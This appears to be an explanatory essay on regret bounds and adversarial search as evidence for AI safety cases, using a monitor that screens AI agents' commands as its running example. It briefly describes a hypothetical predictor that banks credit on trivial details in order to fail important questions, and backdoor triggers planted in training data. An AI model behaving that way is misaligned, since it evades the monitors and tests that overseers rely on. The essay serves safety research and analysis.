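# Searching a trained model for every failure, and what regret bounds can prove about its safety

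## Failure inputs, average performance and regret bounds

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts in response to data. Developers test a model before they release it, but the inputs it receives afterwards are never exactly the ones they tried. A *failure input* is an input on which the model's output is unacceptable by a stated test, such as a dangerous request that a chatbot answered or a harmful command that a monitoring program let through. Could developers find all of a model's failure inputs before release? If they found most of them, could a theorem about learning guarantee that the model is safe despite the ones they missed?

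The first question concerns *adversarial search*, a deliberate search by people or programs for a given model's failure inputs. It is commonly called red-teaming when people or AI attackers do the searching. *Adversarial training* repeats two steps: search for failure inputs, then train the model on those found. The second question belongs to online learning, the branch of learning theory that studies programs that keep learning while in use. Its central results are *regret bounds*, proven limits on how much worse such a program does over a long run of decisions than the best model in some fixed set.

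If a search before release could trigger every mistake that a regret bound permits, few would remain afterwards. Nobody has a search that complete or knows the exact bound for a large neural network. The practical question is what an incomplete search and an approximate bound can contribute to a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given deployment.

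### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a model screens the commands an AI agent tries to run on a company's servers. It labels each command "allow" or "block", and an auditor later establishes which label was right. A wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right label has a loss of 0. People who ask for a guarantee about this model may mean quite different things.

They may mean average performance on a fixed distribution. A distribution gives every possible command a probability, and the *failure rate* is the probability of failure on an input drawn from a stated distribution. A developer can estimate it by picking ten thousand of last month's commands at random and counting the errors. The estimate stays informative as long as new commands come from the same distribution.

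Regret theory does not assume that commands are drawn from a distribution. They may arrive in any order and from any source, including an attacker who studies the screen's past answers. The screen continues to learn from the auditor's verdicts through *online training*, which means training a model on the inputs it meets in deployment. The theory guarantees that, averaged over the whole sequence, the screen errs hardly more often than the best of a fixed set of candidate screens would have on the same commands. It cannot guarantee few errors in absolute terms, because an attacker might find commands that no available model can judge.

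A safety engineer would most like to know that the model doesn't fail on any input. That claim is stronger than a claim about either average, and a single failure input refutes it, however improbable the input was in testing.

The term "worst-case" can be confusing here because writers on online learning also use it. Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) describes its subject as regret minimization under worst-case assumptions. The worst case there is taken over sequences of inputs, but the bound limits only the total regret over a sequence, so any single decision in it may still be as bad as possible.

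Whether good average performance is enough depends on the setting. A setting is *low-stakes* if a small number of bad decisions is tolerable, as when a wrongly allowed command wastes an hour of computing time. It is *high-stakes* if even a few are intolerable, as when the command erases the only copy of a bank's records.

### Regret, and the case of one perfect model

Online learning proceeds in rounds. In round t the learner receives an input x<sub>t</sub>, makes a prediction p<sub>t</sub>, then receives the true answer y<sub>t</sub> and incurs a loss ℓ(p<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>). The *comparison class*, H, is the set of models that serves as the yardstick. Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, defines the regret after T rounds in a form equivalent to

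$$\text{Regret}_T(H)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(p_t,y_t)\;-\;\min_{h\in H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(h(x_t),y_t).$$

*Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in the comparison class on the same inputs. The best model is identified in hindsight, once all T answers are known. A *regret bound* is a proven upper limit on regret as a function of T, often of the form C√T. Here, *constant* refers both to the factor C and to the quantities that go into it, such as the size of the comparison class or the largest possible loss. A C√T bound limits the average regret per decision to C/√T, which approaches zero as T grows.

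The simplest result assumes that one of N candidate models is perfect, but the learner does not know which. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) analyses the halving algorithm for this case. The algorithm keeps a list of the candidates that have agreed with every true answer so far. For each new input, it predicts what most of them predict. After seeing the true answer, it removes every candidate that was wrong.

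The proof that this works is short. Suppose the algorithm makes a mistake. Then at least half of the list voted for the wrong answer, and all of those candidates drop out. After M mistakes the list holds at most N/2<sup>M</sup> candidates. The perfect candidate never drops out, so the list always holds at least one. Hence 1 ≤ N/2<sup>M</sup>, which rearranges to

$$M\le\log_2 N.$$

With a million candidates, log₂ N is 19.9, so the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes, however long the sequence runs and whoever chooses the inputs. The bound is this low because the algorithm follows the majority vote. A learner that follows any one candidate still on the list can make N − 1 mistakes, or 999,999 here, since each mistake may remove only the candidate it was following.

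The halving bound is useless for an infinite class, and an example in Shalev-Shwartz's survey shows how much harder an arbitrary sequence can be than a fixed distribution. For every threshold a between 0 and 1, let there be a model that answers "yes" to an input x exactly when x is greater than a. An adversary first asks about ½ and declares the learner's answer wrong, whatever it is. This halves the interval in which the true threshold can lie. The adversary then asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval, again declares the answer wrong, and repeats this in every round. The learner always errs, yet at each stage some threshold is consistent with every answer the adversary has declared correct. With independent draws from one distribution, the same class is about as easy to learn as a class can be. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the standard measure of difficulty in that setting,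 is 1. Learning is easier there because random draws rarely land in the shrinking interval where the threshold could still lie.

The number of mistakes an adversary can force in this way is the Littlestone dimension of the class. It is infinite for the thresholds and at most log₂ N for a class of N models. Shalev-Shwartz shows that if some model in the class is perfect, an optimal learner never makes more mistakes than this.

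### Bounds when no model is perfect

We can't expect any candidate for the command screen to be perfect. The halving algorithm removes a candidate after a single mistake, so it would eventually remove them all, including the best one. Shalev-Shwartz credits Thomas Cover with identifying a more basic obstacle. Suppose the comparison class contains only two screens, one that always allows and one that always blocks, and an adversary waits for the learner's answer and then declares the opposite to be true. The learner makes T mistakes in T rounds. One of the two fixed screens is right at least half the time, so the regret is at least T/2, and the average regret never falls below 1/2.

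Randomizing the learner's answers removes this obstacle. The learner commits only to a probability of answering "block", and the adversary must fix the true answer before the learner's answer is drawn. The adversary may still know the learner's method and all its earlier random draws. The bound is now on the learner's expected loss.

Weighted voting, or Weighted Majority, exploits this freedom. Every candidate starts with the same weight. After each round the algorithm multiplies a candidate's weight by e<sup>−ηz</sup>, where z is the loss that candidate would have incurred and η is a small positive number, the learning rate. In each round the learner follows one candidate, which it picks at random with probability proportional to weight. Poor candidates fade but never vanish, so a good candidate survives its slips. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most

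$$\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\,\ln N},$$

where T is the number of decisions, N the number of candidates and ln the natural logarithm.

Shalev-Shwartz states this figure for yes/no questions; the proof that he works out for general costs between 0 and 1 gives the looser 2√(T ln N). The sharper figure holds for general costs as well, by a standard argument. Let every weight start at 1, so that the total weight W starts at N. Write L for the learner's total expected loss and L* for the total loss of the best candidate. An inequality due to Hoeffding, for quantities between 0 and 1, implies that each round changes ln W by at most −η times the learner's expected loss in that round, plus η²/8. After T rounds, therefore, ln W is at most ln N − ηL + η²T/8. But W cannot be smaller than the weight of the best candidate alone, which is e<sup>−ηL*</sup>. Putting the two facts together gives

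$$L-L^*\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term falls as η grows and the second rises. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes them equal, and their sum is then √((T/2) ln N).

Some numbers help. With a million candidates (ln N ≈ 13.8) and a billion decisions, the bound is √(5 × 10⁸ × 13.8), or about 83,000 units of excess loss. For the command screen that means about 83,000 more errors than the best candidate makes. Per decision it is 8.3 × 10⁻⁵, one extra error in about 12,000 commands. The per-decision figure improves slowly, since halving it takes four times as many decisions:

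| Decisions (T), with N = 10⁶ | Excess loss the bound allows | Per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 83 | 0.083 |
| 10⁶ | 2,600 | 0.0026 |
| 10⁹ | 83,000 | 0.000083 |

The size of the class matters much less. Raising N from a million to a trillion increases the bound by only 41 per cent, to about 118,000. Small differences in the theorem can change the bound by more than that. The looser version, 2√(T ln N), gives 235,000 for the original example. Choosing η also requires knowing T in advance. A standard remedy is to restart the algorithm on periods of doubling length, which multiplies the bound by about 3.4.

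Large models do not come as a list of candidates. They have continuous parameters, and training moves those parameters by gradient descent: after each round it takes a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If every round's loss is a convex function of the parameters (bowl-shaped, roughly, with no separate valleys), then the regret against any fixed setting u of the parameters is at most

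$$DG\sqrt{T},$$

where D is the distance from the starting parameters to u and G is the length of the largest gradient. Shalev-Shwartz derives this bound under other letters. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) gives one of the same order, with D as the diameter of the whole set of permitted parameters.

The derivation is worth following because convexity enters at a single step. Write w<sub>t</sub> for the parameters in round t and g<sub>t</sub> for the gradient there, so that the update is w<sub>t+1</sub> = w<sub>t</sub> − ηg<sub>t</sub>. Expanding the square gives

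$$\|w_{t+1}-u\|^2=\|w_t-u\|^2-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(w_t-u)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

Adding this up over all rounds cancels the intermediate distances, and what remains is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\cdot(w_t-u)\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2}.$$

With η = D/(G√T), the right-hand side equals DG√T. This bound on the left-hand side holds for a loss of any shape, but bounding the regret requires convexity. The tangent to a convex loss f<sub>t</sub> at w<sub>t</sub> lies on or below the function everywhere, so f<sub>t</sub>(w<sub>t</sub>) − f<sub>t</sub>(u) ≤ g<sub>t</sub>·(w<sub>t</sub> − u). Summing this inequality over t shows that the regret is at most the left-hand side, and therefore at most DG√T.

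Without convexity, the conclusion can fail. For example, a loss could be the same in every round and have two local minima, one deeper than the other. A learner that starts at the shallower minimum has zero gradient and never moves. A comparator at the deeper minimum has a lower loss by a fixed amount each round, so the regret grows in proportion to T. Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters, so the theorem does not establish whether these networks obey a similar bound.

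The small steps matter as well. Shalev-Shwartz gives a one-parameter example in which a developer who retrains from scratch each round, and deploys whatever fits all past data best, does as badly as possible. The parameter w ranges from −1 to 1. The loss is −w/2 in the first round and then alternates between w and −w. The best fit to past data therefore alternates between 1 and −1, and its loss is 1 in every round after the first. The total loss over T rounds is about T, while keeping w at 0 gives a total loss of 0.

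The analysis so far assumes that the learner finds out, after each decision, what loss the alternatives would have incurred. This is realistic for the command screen, where the auditor's verdict settles which candidates were right, but not for an assistant that writes replies, where a rating covers only the reply given. This limited feedback is called bandit feedback, after a gambler who chooses among slot machines and learns the payout only of the one he played. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's June 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook adds a case in between, a spam filter that gets user feedback only on the emails that reach the inbox.

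Weighted voting still works with bandit feedback if the learner replaces the missing costs by estimates. For the option it chose, the estimate is the observed cost divided by the probability with which it chose that option; for every other option the estimate is zero. On average these estimates equal the true costs, but they fluctuate a great deal. For d options and costs between 0 and 1, the bound on expected regret becomes

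$$2\sqrt{d\,\log(d)\,T},$$

where log is again the natural logarithm. The extra factor of √d, compared with 2√(T ln d) under full feedback, is the price of the missing information, and Shalev-Shwartz notes that this dependence on d is unavoidable. It can be steep. With a million options and a billion decisions the bound is about 235 million, or 0.235 per decision, against 0.000235 for the same algorithm with full feedback.

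### What a regret bound leaves out

A regret bound limits only the difference between the learner's errors and those of the best model in the comparison class, so it doesn't measure how good that model is. Suppose the best of the million candidate screens misjudges one command in a hundred. Over a billion commands it makes ten million errors, and the learner may make up to 83,000 more, so regret is less than one per cent of the total. The class might also contain an excellent model for last year's commands but none for this year's. The bound would still hold after the commands changed, but the learner and the best model in the class would both do badly. An argument for safety therefore needs a separate premise, that some single model in the class does well on the inputs that will arrive. A larger class makes this premise easier to defend but increases the constant in the bound.

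Sharper bounds also apply when the comparison class contains a very good candidate. For weighted voting, Shalev-Shwartz proves that the learner's expected loss is at most twice the best candidate's loss plus 4 ln N, where N is the number of candidates. If one of the million candidates is perfect, the learner makes at most about 55 expected errors over any number of decisions. The figure of 83,000 is an upper bound for every possible sequence, and the result for a particular sequence may be far lower.

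A bound also doesn't determine when the losses occur. Littlestone illustrates this with an adversary who repeats one input for as long as he likes before moving on to inputs that the learner cannot yet handle. If the halving algorithm starts with a million candidates and receives the same command a billion times, it errs at most once and then looks flawless for the remaining rounds. But it may still have half a million candidates that agree about that command and disagree about others, so it could make as many as 18 more mistakes.

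*Unused regret* here means the bound minus the regret observed so far. It can be larger than the bound, because a learner that changes over time may beat every fixed model and so have negative regret. If weighted voting has accumulated a regret of 3,000 after a billion decisions, its unused regret is about 80,000. The next 80,000 decisions could all be wrong, on inputs that the best candidate handles correctly, without contradicting the theorem, although a real learner may well do far better. One proposal is to force these errors to occur during training, where they do no harm.

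The proofs above also assume that feedback on each decision arrives before the next one is due. *Latency* (k) is the number of decisions made before feedback on a decision has changed the model. One simple way to handle the delay is to run k copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy makes every k-th decision and gets feedback before its next turn. Each copy of the halving algorithm can then make up to log₂ N mistakes. With a million candidates and a latency of 1,000, the limit rises from 19 mistakes to 19,000.

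### Freezing the model

Developers often release a *frozen model*, one whose parameters no longer change after training. A regret bound does not apply to it. Cesa-Bianchi states in his foreword that regret measures a learning algorithm as it runs on a sequence of data, not a static model produced by training. For example, the halving algorithm's proof relies on every mistake shortening the list of candidates. If the list is frozen, mistakes no longer shorten it, so the model can repeat the same error without limit.

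A regret bound can still give a guarantee for a frozen model if the T training inputs are independent draws from a single distribution, an assumption that online learning doesn't otherwise need. The technique, called online-to-batch conversion, runs the online learner through the inputs once, keeps all T versions of the model produced along the way, and freezes one chosen at random.

Version t has learned only from inputs 1 to t − 1, so its expected loss on input t is the same as its expected loss on any new draw from the distribution. The expected loss of a version chosen at random from all T therefore equals the online learner's expected average loss during training. The regret bound limits that average to the expected loss of the best model in the class plus the regret divided by T. In the running example, the frozen screen's expected failure rate exceeds the best candidate's by at most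 8.3 × 10⁻⁵.

This result holds for a version picked at random, or for the average of all versions if the loss is convex. The proof does not cover the last version, which a developer would naturally ship. The result holds only in expectation, but Shalev-Shwartz notes that a simple repetition argument turns it into one that holds with high probability.

The larger limitation is that the conversion requires deployment inputs to come from the same distribution as the training inputs. If they don't, the figure of 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ no longer applies. An attacker who looks for failure inputs deliberately changes the distribution. Even if the distribution stays the same, the guarantee is still an average, and a frozen model's excess errors accumulate at a constant rate. Over a trillion decisions, 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per decision allows about 83 million excess errors. A learner that kept training throughout would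 have a bound of 2.6 million.

For a guarantee on every input, the conversion needs something much stronger than random draws. Littlestone, building on Dana Angluin's work on learning from queries, shows that a *counterexample oracle* would suffice. This is an idealised searcher that returns a failure input whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. A learner with a proven mistake bound submits its current model to the oracle, learns from the failure input it gets back, and repeats this with the revised model until the oracle finds none. Each failure input is a mistake by the current model, so it counts against the mistake bound. The number of submissions is therefore at most the mistake bound plus one, and the final model is right on every input.

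For the halving algorithm with a million candidates, this procedure takes at most 19 failure inputs and 20 submissions. The developer can then freeze the model, and neither a change of distribution nor an attacker can make it fail, provided that the class contains a perfect model and the oracle's final report is true. A red team can supply failure inputs as the oracle does, but a failure input may still exist when the red team finds none.

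## The argument for using up the regret before deployment

The proposal to force a model's errors during training relies on those errors counting against the regret bound, so that once they have used it up, little room remains for more after release. The plan is attractive because this conclusion would hold for any inputs the model receives. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute, lists shifts in the input distribution and worst-case prompts from an adversary among the reasons a model that does well on its training loss may still act unsafely. Using up the bound during training would seem to protect against both.

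### How much loss would remain

Suppose the bound C√T holds at every T, and the learner's regret after T<sub>0</sub> decisions equals C√T<sub>0</sub> exactly. Let h<sub>0</sub> be the model in the comparison class with the lowest loss up to that point. Over all T<sub>0</sub> + n decisions, the learner's loss exceeds that of h<sub>0</sub> by at most C√(T<sub>0</sub> + n), since h<sub>0</sub> can't do better than the best model in the class. But the gap had already reached C√T<sub>0</sub> before the last n decisions began. In those n decisions, the learner's excess loss over h<sub>0</sub> is therefore at most

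$$C\sqrt{T_0+n}-C\sqrt{T_0}=\frac{Cn}{\sqrt{T_0+n}+\sqrt{T_0}}\le\frac{Cn}{2\sqrt{T_0}}.$$

Take the command screen again, with a million candidates and 10⁸ training decisions. For weighted voting C is √(½ ln N), or about 2.63, so the bound is about 26,300. Once training has used all of it, the excess per further decision is at most 2.63/20,000, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. That is one error in about 7,600 commands beyond those that h<sub>0</sub> makes. (These figures assume a T fixed in advance; a bound valid throughout is about 3.4 times as large.)

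If training used up only 5,000 units of regret, 21,300 would remain, enough for every one of the next 21,300 commands to go wrong. The table shows the largest excess loss over h<sub>0</sub> that the bound allows in deployments of different lengths.

| Further decisions (n) | Regret after training: 26,300 | Regret after training: 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1.3 | 10,000 (all of them) |
| 10⁶ | 131 | 21,400 |
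| 10⁸ | 10,900 | 32,200 |
| 10¹⁰ | 238,000 | 259,000 |

Using up the regret matters a great deal over the first ten thousand decisions but hardly at all over the first ten billion. It would be most valuable in high-stakes settings, where a run of early errors could do irreversible damage.

Much of the plan's appeal comes from the case n = 1, where a theorem about averages would give a guarantee about single inputs. The derivation allows any command to come next, so for every command that h<sub>0</sub> judges correctly, the screen's probability of misjudging it at the end of training is at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

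However, the guarantee weakens over time because the bound keeps growing. If the screen errs exactly as often as h<sub>0</sub> over the next 10⁸ decisions, it will end with 10,900 units of unused regret, and the errors this allows could again come in one run.

### What the argument assumes

The argument has four premises: the developer knows the bound exactly, the search finds every mistake, the model that did best in training also does well later, and the learner keeps learning.

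If the developer's figure is too low by just one unit in 26,300, a whole unit of regret remains, and the screen could be certain to fail on the next command. The two bounds for weighted voting in Shalev-Shwartz's survey differ by far more than that. The looser one, 2√(T ln N), is about 74,300, so a developer who could prove only that bound would think a regret of 26,300 had used up only about a third of it.

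A mistake found by the search adds to the regret only if h<sub>0</sub> avoids it. If a red team finds 30,000 commands that both the screen and h<sub>0</sub> misjudge, the regret does not change. To raise it from 5,000 to the bound, the team would need at least 21,300 mistakes that h<sub>0</sub> does not share, and these become harder to find as training moves the screen closer to h<sub>0</sub>.

The premise about the best model is easy to overlook because the derivation places no restriction on the inputs. But the derivation does fix which model the learner is compared with. Suppose another candidate, h<sub>1</sub>, made a million more errors than h<sub>0</sub> in training, one extra per hundred commands, but is much better on the commands that arrive after release. The learner can then make a million more errors than h<sub>1</sub> after release, on top of the small allowance calculated above,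 without exceeding the bound. Weighted voting can behave this way. By the end of training almost all the weight may lie on h<sub>0</sub>, and h<sub>1</sub> overtakes it only after h<sub>0</sub> has made a million more errors than h<sub>1</sub> on the new commands. Until then, the screen performs badly even though the bound holds.

If training had used up the bound completely, the developer could freeze the screen at that point and the limit of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ would still apply, because it would cover every command the screen could receive next. If even one unit of regret were left unused, a frozen screen could be certain to fail on some command and would repeat the error whenever that command came up. A screen that kept learning could lose only the remaining unit plus whatever the growing bound added.

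### A limit that good models do not reach

Another difficulty would remain even if the search were perfect and the constant exact, because the bound is only an upper limit on regret, and the regret of a learner with a good comparison class may never come near it.

This follows from a small change in the proof for weighted voting. Let W be the total weight, L the learner's expected loss and L* the loss of the best candidate. For any candidate's loss z between 0 and 1, e<sup>−ηz</sup> is at most 1 − (1 − e<sup>−η</sup>)z, so each round lowers ln W by at least (1 − e<sup>−η</sup>) times the learner's expected loss in that round. Since ln W starts at ln N and never falls below −ηL*,

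$$L\le\frac{\ln N+\eta L^*}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

For 10⁸ decisions, the learning rate η that gives the bound of 26,300 is about 0.00105, and it limits the regret L − L* to at most about 13,150 + 0.00053 L*. If one candidate is perfect, L* is zero and the limit is about 13,150, half the bound. If the best candidate misjudges one command in a hundred, the limit is about 13,700. The regret could reach 26,300 only if the best candidate misjudged about a quarter of the training commands, or 25 million, and nobody would deploy a screen from such a class.

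So a developer with a good class of candidates will always finish training with a large amount of unused regret, however hard the red team works. The developer can't tell from this amount whether the search missed some failure inputs or there were none left to find. The developer could switch to the sharper formula, but it depends on L*, which the developer doesn't know for future decisions.

### Using the bound on total loss instead

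The plan is infeasible because developers don't know the exact bound and can't do adversarial training thorough enough to find every possible mistake. The second problem is much more important. Better theory might supply a constant for the bound, but developers would still have to find the inputs that cause failures.

The bound also has a more modest use that requires no search. In the example, the learner's average loss over 10⁸ decisions exceeds the best candidate's by at most 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, however much of its regret it has used.

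Iterated amplification, a training scheme that Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, shows how this could be used in an argument for safety. When a task is too hard for people to grade directly, the scheme splits it into easier subtasks, runs the same model on each, and combines the answers. The combined system is slower than the model alone but more capable, so it can supply the model's training signal.

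Suppose the combined system succeeds at the hard task whenever the model handles most subtasks well, and some model in the comparison class would handle them well. If training has a regret bound against that class, continued training eventually makes the model good at the subtasks on average, so the combined system succeeds at the hard task on average. This holds even if the tasks change during training, provided a single model in the class would have handled all of them well. The regret bound doesn't show that such a model exists, so a developer would have to support that assumption with tests on simple subtasks and an argument that the remaining ones are not much harder than things the system already does.

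Unused regret causes trouble here too. With 1,000 units unused, a developer who asks the same question a hundred times can't conclude that at least one answer is probably right. The objection is correct, but the developer can overcome it by asking more times. If some model in the class would answer correctly every time, asking slightly more than 1,000 times guarantees a correct answer, and the extra questions may add very little to the cost of training. This is practical only where questions are easy to repeat and wrong answers do no harm, as when one model tests another before release, and not for an agent that deletes records.

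### Credit from trivial successes

A thousand repetitions may also be far too few, because unused regret can grow well beyond the bound itself. *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay on what to assume about a powerful predictor, describes one that is at least as good overall as any strategy a person could carry out, and far better than people at some trivial detail that looks random to them. Each time it gets the detail right, it gains a point that can offset a completely wrong answer to an important question. If the trivial details outnumber the important questions, it can get every important question wrong and still match the best human strategy's total score.

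Suppose the command screen makes 200,000 fewer errors than the best candidate on commands of no consequence. Its regret is then −200,000 and its unused regret about 226,000. Even if a red team had raised the regret to the bound, the screen would undo that work as soon as it began to do well on routine traffic, because each command that it gets right and h<sub>0</sub> gets wrong adds one unit of unused regret.

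*Online guarantees and AI control* proposes comparing the predictor with modified versions of itself. A person who could consult the predictor would accept its answers on the details and use ordinary judgement for the important questions, and this combination would score much better than a predictor that needlessly loses points. If the comparison class includes the combination, a small regret against the class rules out the bad behaviour. For the command screen, the combination would make about 226,000 fewer errors than the learner, a gap far larger than a regret bound of 26,300 allows. Adding modified versions to the class raises the bound, but only slightly if they are few.

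The essay calls the bad behaviour very unnatural and its own remedy unsatisfying, and both judgements seem right. No known training method would make a predictor save up points in order to waste them on important questions. But a model could have the same effect without any strategy if it does very well on common, easy inputs and fails on rare, important ones. A bound on total loss does not distinguish this from the strategic case. The remedy works only if the modified versions can tell which decisions are important, and that may be the hard part when the attack is unfamiliar.

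### When human feedback is too slow

Any regret not used up before release can occur at any time afterward, and a model that learns from people will then need more of their attention. Suppose the commands on the company's servers change a year after the screen's release, and the screen begins to misjudge them. Only the human auditor's verdicts can correct it, but AI agents may issue commands far faster than any person can judge them. The company must either slow the agents down and fall behind competitors who don't, or let them continue with less feedback than safety requires.

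The regret bound is larger when the auditor checks fewer commands. If the auditor checks one command in a hundred, chosen at random, the screen learns from only 10⁶ of the 10⁸ commands, and its regret bound on those is about 2,630. Because the checked commands are a fair sample, the expected regret on all commands can be a hundred times as large, about 263,000, compared with a bound of 26,300 when every command is checked. This calculation still assumes that each verdict arrives before the next command.

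Any learning system may need new data when its inputs change, but only some have to get it from people. A program that maximises trading profit gets its corrections from the market as quickly as prices move, while a program meant to act as its overseers would wish has to wait for them to give feedback. Slow human feedback therefore puts the safer design at a particular disadvantage.

Iterated amplification might solve this problem. If people answer only small, simple questions, and the system builds everything else from those answers, then the questions might look much the same however unusual the overall task becomes. A model that learned to answer them in training might keep answering correctly after the world changed, with little new human data. Removing people from the process altogether would also solve the problem. Neither possibility has been proved, and if both fail, developers would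 have to rely on informal measures, such as training on a wide range of plausible future situations and making the human questions abstract enough not to depend on details that change. Those measures may help a good deal, but they don't limit how much of the missing regret appears or when.

### A search that misses nothing

The original plan does work when one candidate is perfect and the halving algorithm has access to a counterexample oracle. Angluin called each submission to such an oracle an equivalence query. If the company has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) candidate screens, twenty counterexamples leave only the perfect one.

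Reaching the limit of 20 mistakes proves here that the model is right on every input, so the developer can freeze it without waiting for the oracle's final report. But the model usually won't reach the limit. If the oracle reports after three counterexamples that no failure input exists, the model is already right on every input and will never make the other 17 permitted mistakes. The developer doesn't need to know the bound in this case, because the safety guarantee comes from the oracle's report.

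Finding a failure, which is the oracle's job, can be much harder than learning from it, and no regret bound shortens the search. Suppose one candidate screen allows every command, and each of the other 1,048,575 blocks exactly one command, a different one for each screen. The majority vote then allows every command. If one of those commands is in fact dangerous, the oracle returns it, and that single counterexample identifies the perfect screen. A red team without the oracle has to try the commands one at a time, and in the worst case it tries all 1,048,575 before finding the dangerous one.

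An oracle with a narrower task still helps. Suppose the developer has m training commands with known verdicts, and an attacker can disguise each one in certain ways, such as by renaming files. Given a model and a training command, an attack oracle returns a disguised version on which the model fails, or correctly reports that there is none. The developer cycles through the m commands, retraining on each failure, until m consecutive calls find nothing. If one of the 2²⁰ candidates is right on every disguised version, the halving algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes. Finding each mistake takes at most m calls, and the final clean pass takes m more, so the process takes at most 21m calls. The final screen is then right on every disguised version of every training command, but this guarantee doesn't extend to commands outside the training set.

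All these results assume that one candidate is perfect. If every candidate misjudges some command, an oracle can return failure inputs forever without raising the regret, as long as the best candidate also fails on them. A developer can use random tests in place of the oracle, but a run of tests without failures supports a conclusion only about the failure rate on the distribution the tests were drawn from.

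### Predicting alignment from mistake bounds

In the example with one dangerous command, log₂ N gave a limit of 20 mistakes when the true limit was 1. A developer trying to use up the remaining mistakes would need to know the true limit, which is the Littlestone dimension of the class. In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) study how hard this dimension is to compute, and whether anyone can predict how many mistakes a language model will make when it responds to a restricted request, one that its developers want it to refuse or answer with care.

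The set-up treats writing as online learning. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The safe responses can be represented as a table with a row for every token and a column for every safe response, with a 1 wherever the token occurs in the response. For each candidate token, the learner judges whether it belongs to the safest response to the current request, and a wrong judgement counts as a mistake. If the table includes that response, the most mistakes an optimal learner can make is equal to the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses.

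This number is hard to compute. A 2017 theorem by Manurangsi and Rubinstein shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension to within a constant factor, even with the whole table available. The theorem assumes a standard but unproven hypothesis about how hard certain logic problems are. Spelda and Stritecky conclude from this theorem that a user who can only prompt the model and look up tokens in the table can't predict the number of mistakes before the response exists.

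They argue that an attacker who wants to break the model's safety training in a predictable way faces the same difficulty, a benefit they call safety symmetry. The symmetry holds only if developers keep the safe responses secret. It also fails if an attacker has tampered with the training data so that a hidden trigger word produces harmful answers. The attacker then knows the trigger, and the auditors have to search for it.

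The hardness theorem holds under its assumption, but it is weak evidence about attacks on real models. It proves that some tables are hard, and Spelda and Stritecky get their protection by assuming that the safe responses form such a table. Other tables are easy, as the class with one dangerous command shows. An attacker also doesn't need the mistake bound, because one failure input is enough and trial and error can find one. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible, and claim only that it is computationally hard for attackers to converge on the exact opposite of the preferred safe response.

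Their experiments are small illustrations. They asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, what follows from the hardness of computing the Littlestone dimension, and stipulated that one 13-token sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper was the safe answer. Without the paper, GPT-4o gave a different sentence, which they also accepted as safe. With the paper attached, GPT-4o and three other models began with the expected sentence. When the prompt contained a false hint, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer, which counted as unsafe. The first result shows that a response can differ from the preferred one in most of its tokens and still be safe, so the number of token mistakes is a poor measure of danger.

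A developer trying to use up the regret with a finite class can always calculate log₂ N and be sure that the number of mistakes won't exceed it. But the hardness result means that no efficient method can calculate, for every class, how far the true limit lies below that figure. After the red team finds one mistake out of a permitted 20, the developer may not know whether untried inputs could produce the other 19 or whether those mistakes are impossible.

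## How failure inputs are searched for

A counterexample oracle could tell the developer whether the other 19 mistakes are possible, but real searches try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model might receive. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 20 tokens. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next input to try, and that choice affects which failures they miss.

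### The search as an optimisation problem

Let X be the set of inputs the search may use, and let p<sub>M</sub>(y | x) be the probability that the model M responds to an input x with the output y. A *judge*, which may be a person or a program, gives each output a failure score s(x, y), with higher scores for worse outputs. The search looks for the input with the highest expected score:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x\in X}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_M(\cdot\mid x)}\big[s(x,y)\big].$$

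If the judge gives 1 to unacceptable outputs and 0 to all others, the expected score on an input is the probability that the model fails on it. For a frozen command screen that always gives the same command the same label, this probability is either 0 or 1. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so its developer has to decide how probable an unacceptable reply must be for an input to count as a failure input.

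The input with the highest score may be one that nobody would ever send. A developer who wants to know how a failure would come about in practice can instead fix a bad output y and ask which inputs probably led to it. If inputs arrive with probabilities p(x), Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x)\,p_M(y\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,p_M(y\mid x')}.$$

Suppose one input always produces y but occurs only once in 10¹² inputs, while another produces y one time in a thousand and occurs once in a million inputs. Maximising p(y | x) returns the first input, whereas sampling from p(x | y) returns the second a thousand times as often as the first.

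### People with software aids

People can search for failure inputs with no more access than an ordinary user has. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how much software helps them. The team, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, hired contractors to attack a classifier that filters a story generator's output. The classifier reads three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and has to reject the fourth if it introduces an injury to a character. A failure input is one where the classifier accepts a fourth sentence that introduces an injury. The team chose this task because people can recognise an injury without special training.

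Before any adversarial training, the classifier accepted only 2 of the 2,447 injurious excerpts in a random test set of 100,033. It was so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones, leaving about 73,000 accepted excerpts and a failure rate among them of roughly 0.003 per cent. To find one failure by random sampling, the team would have had to label about 30,000 excerpts, at a cost of about $10,000.

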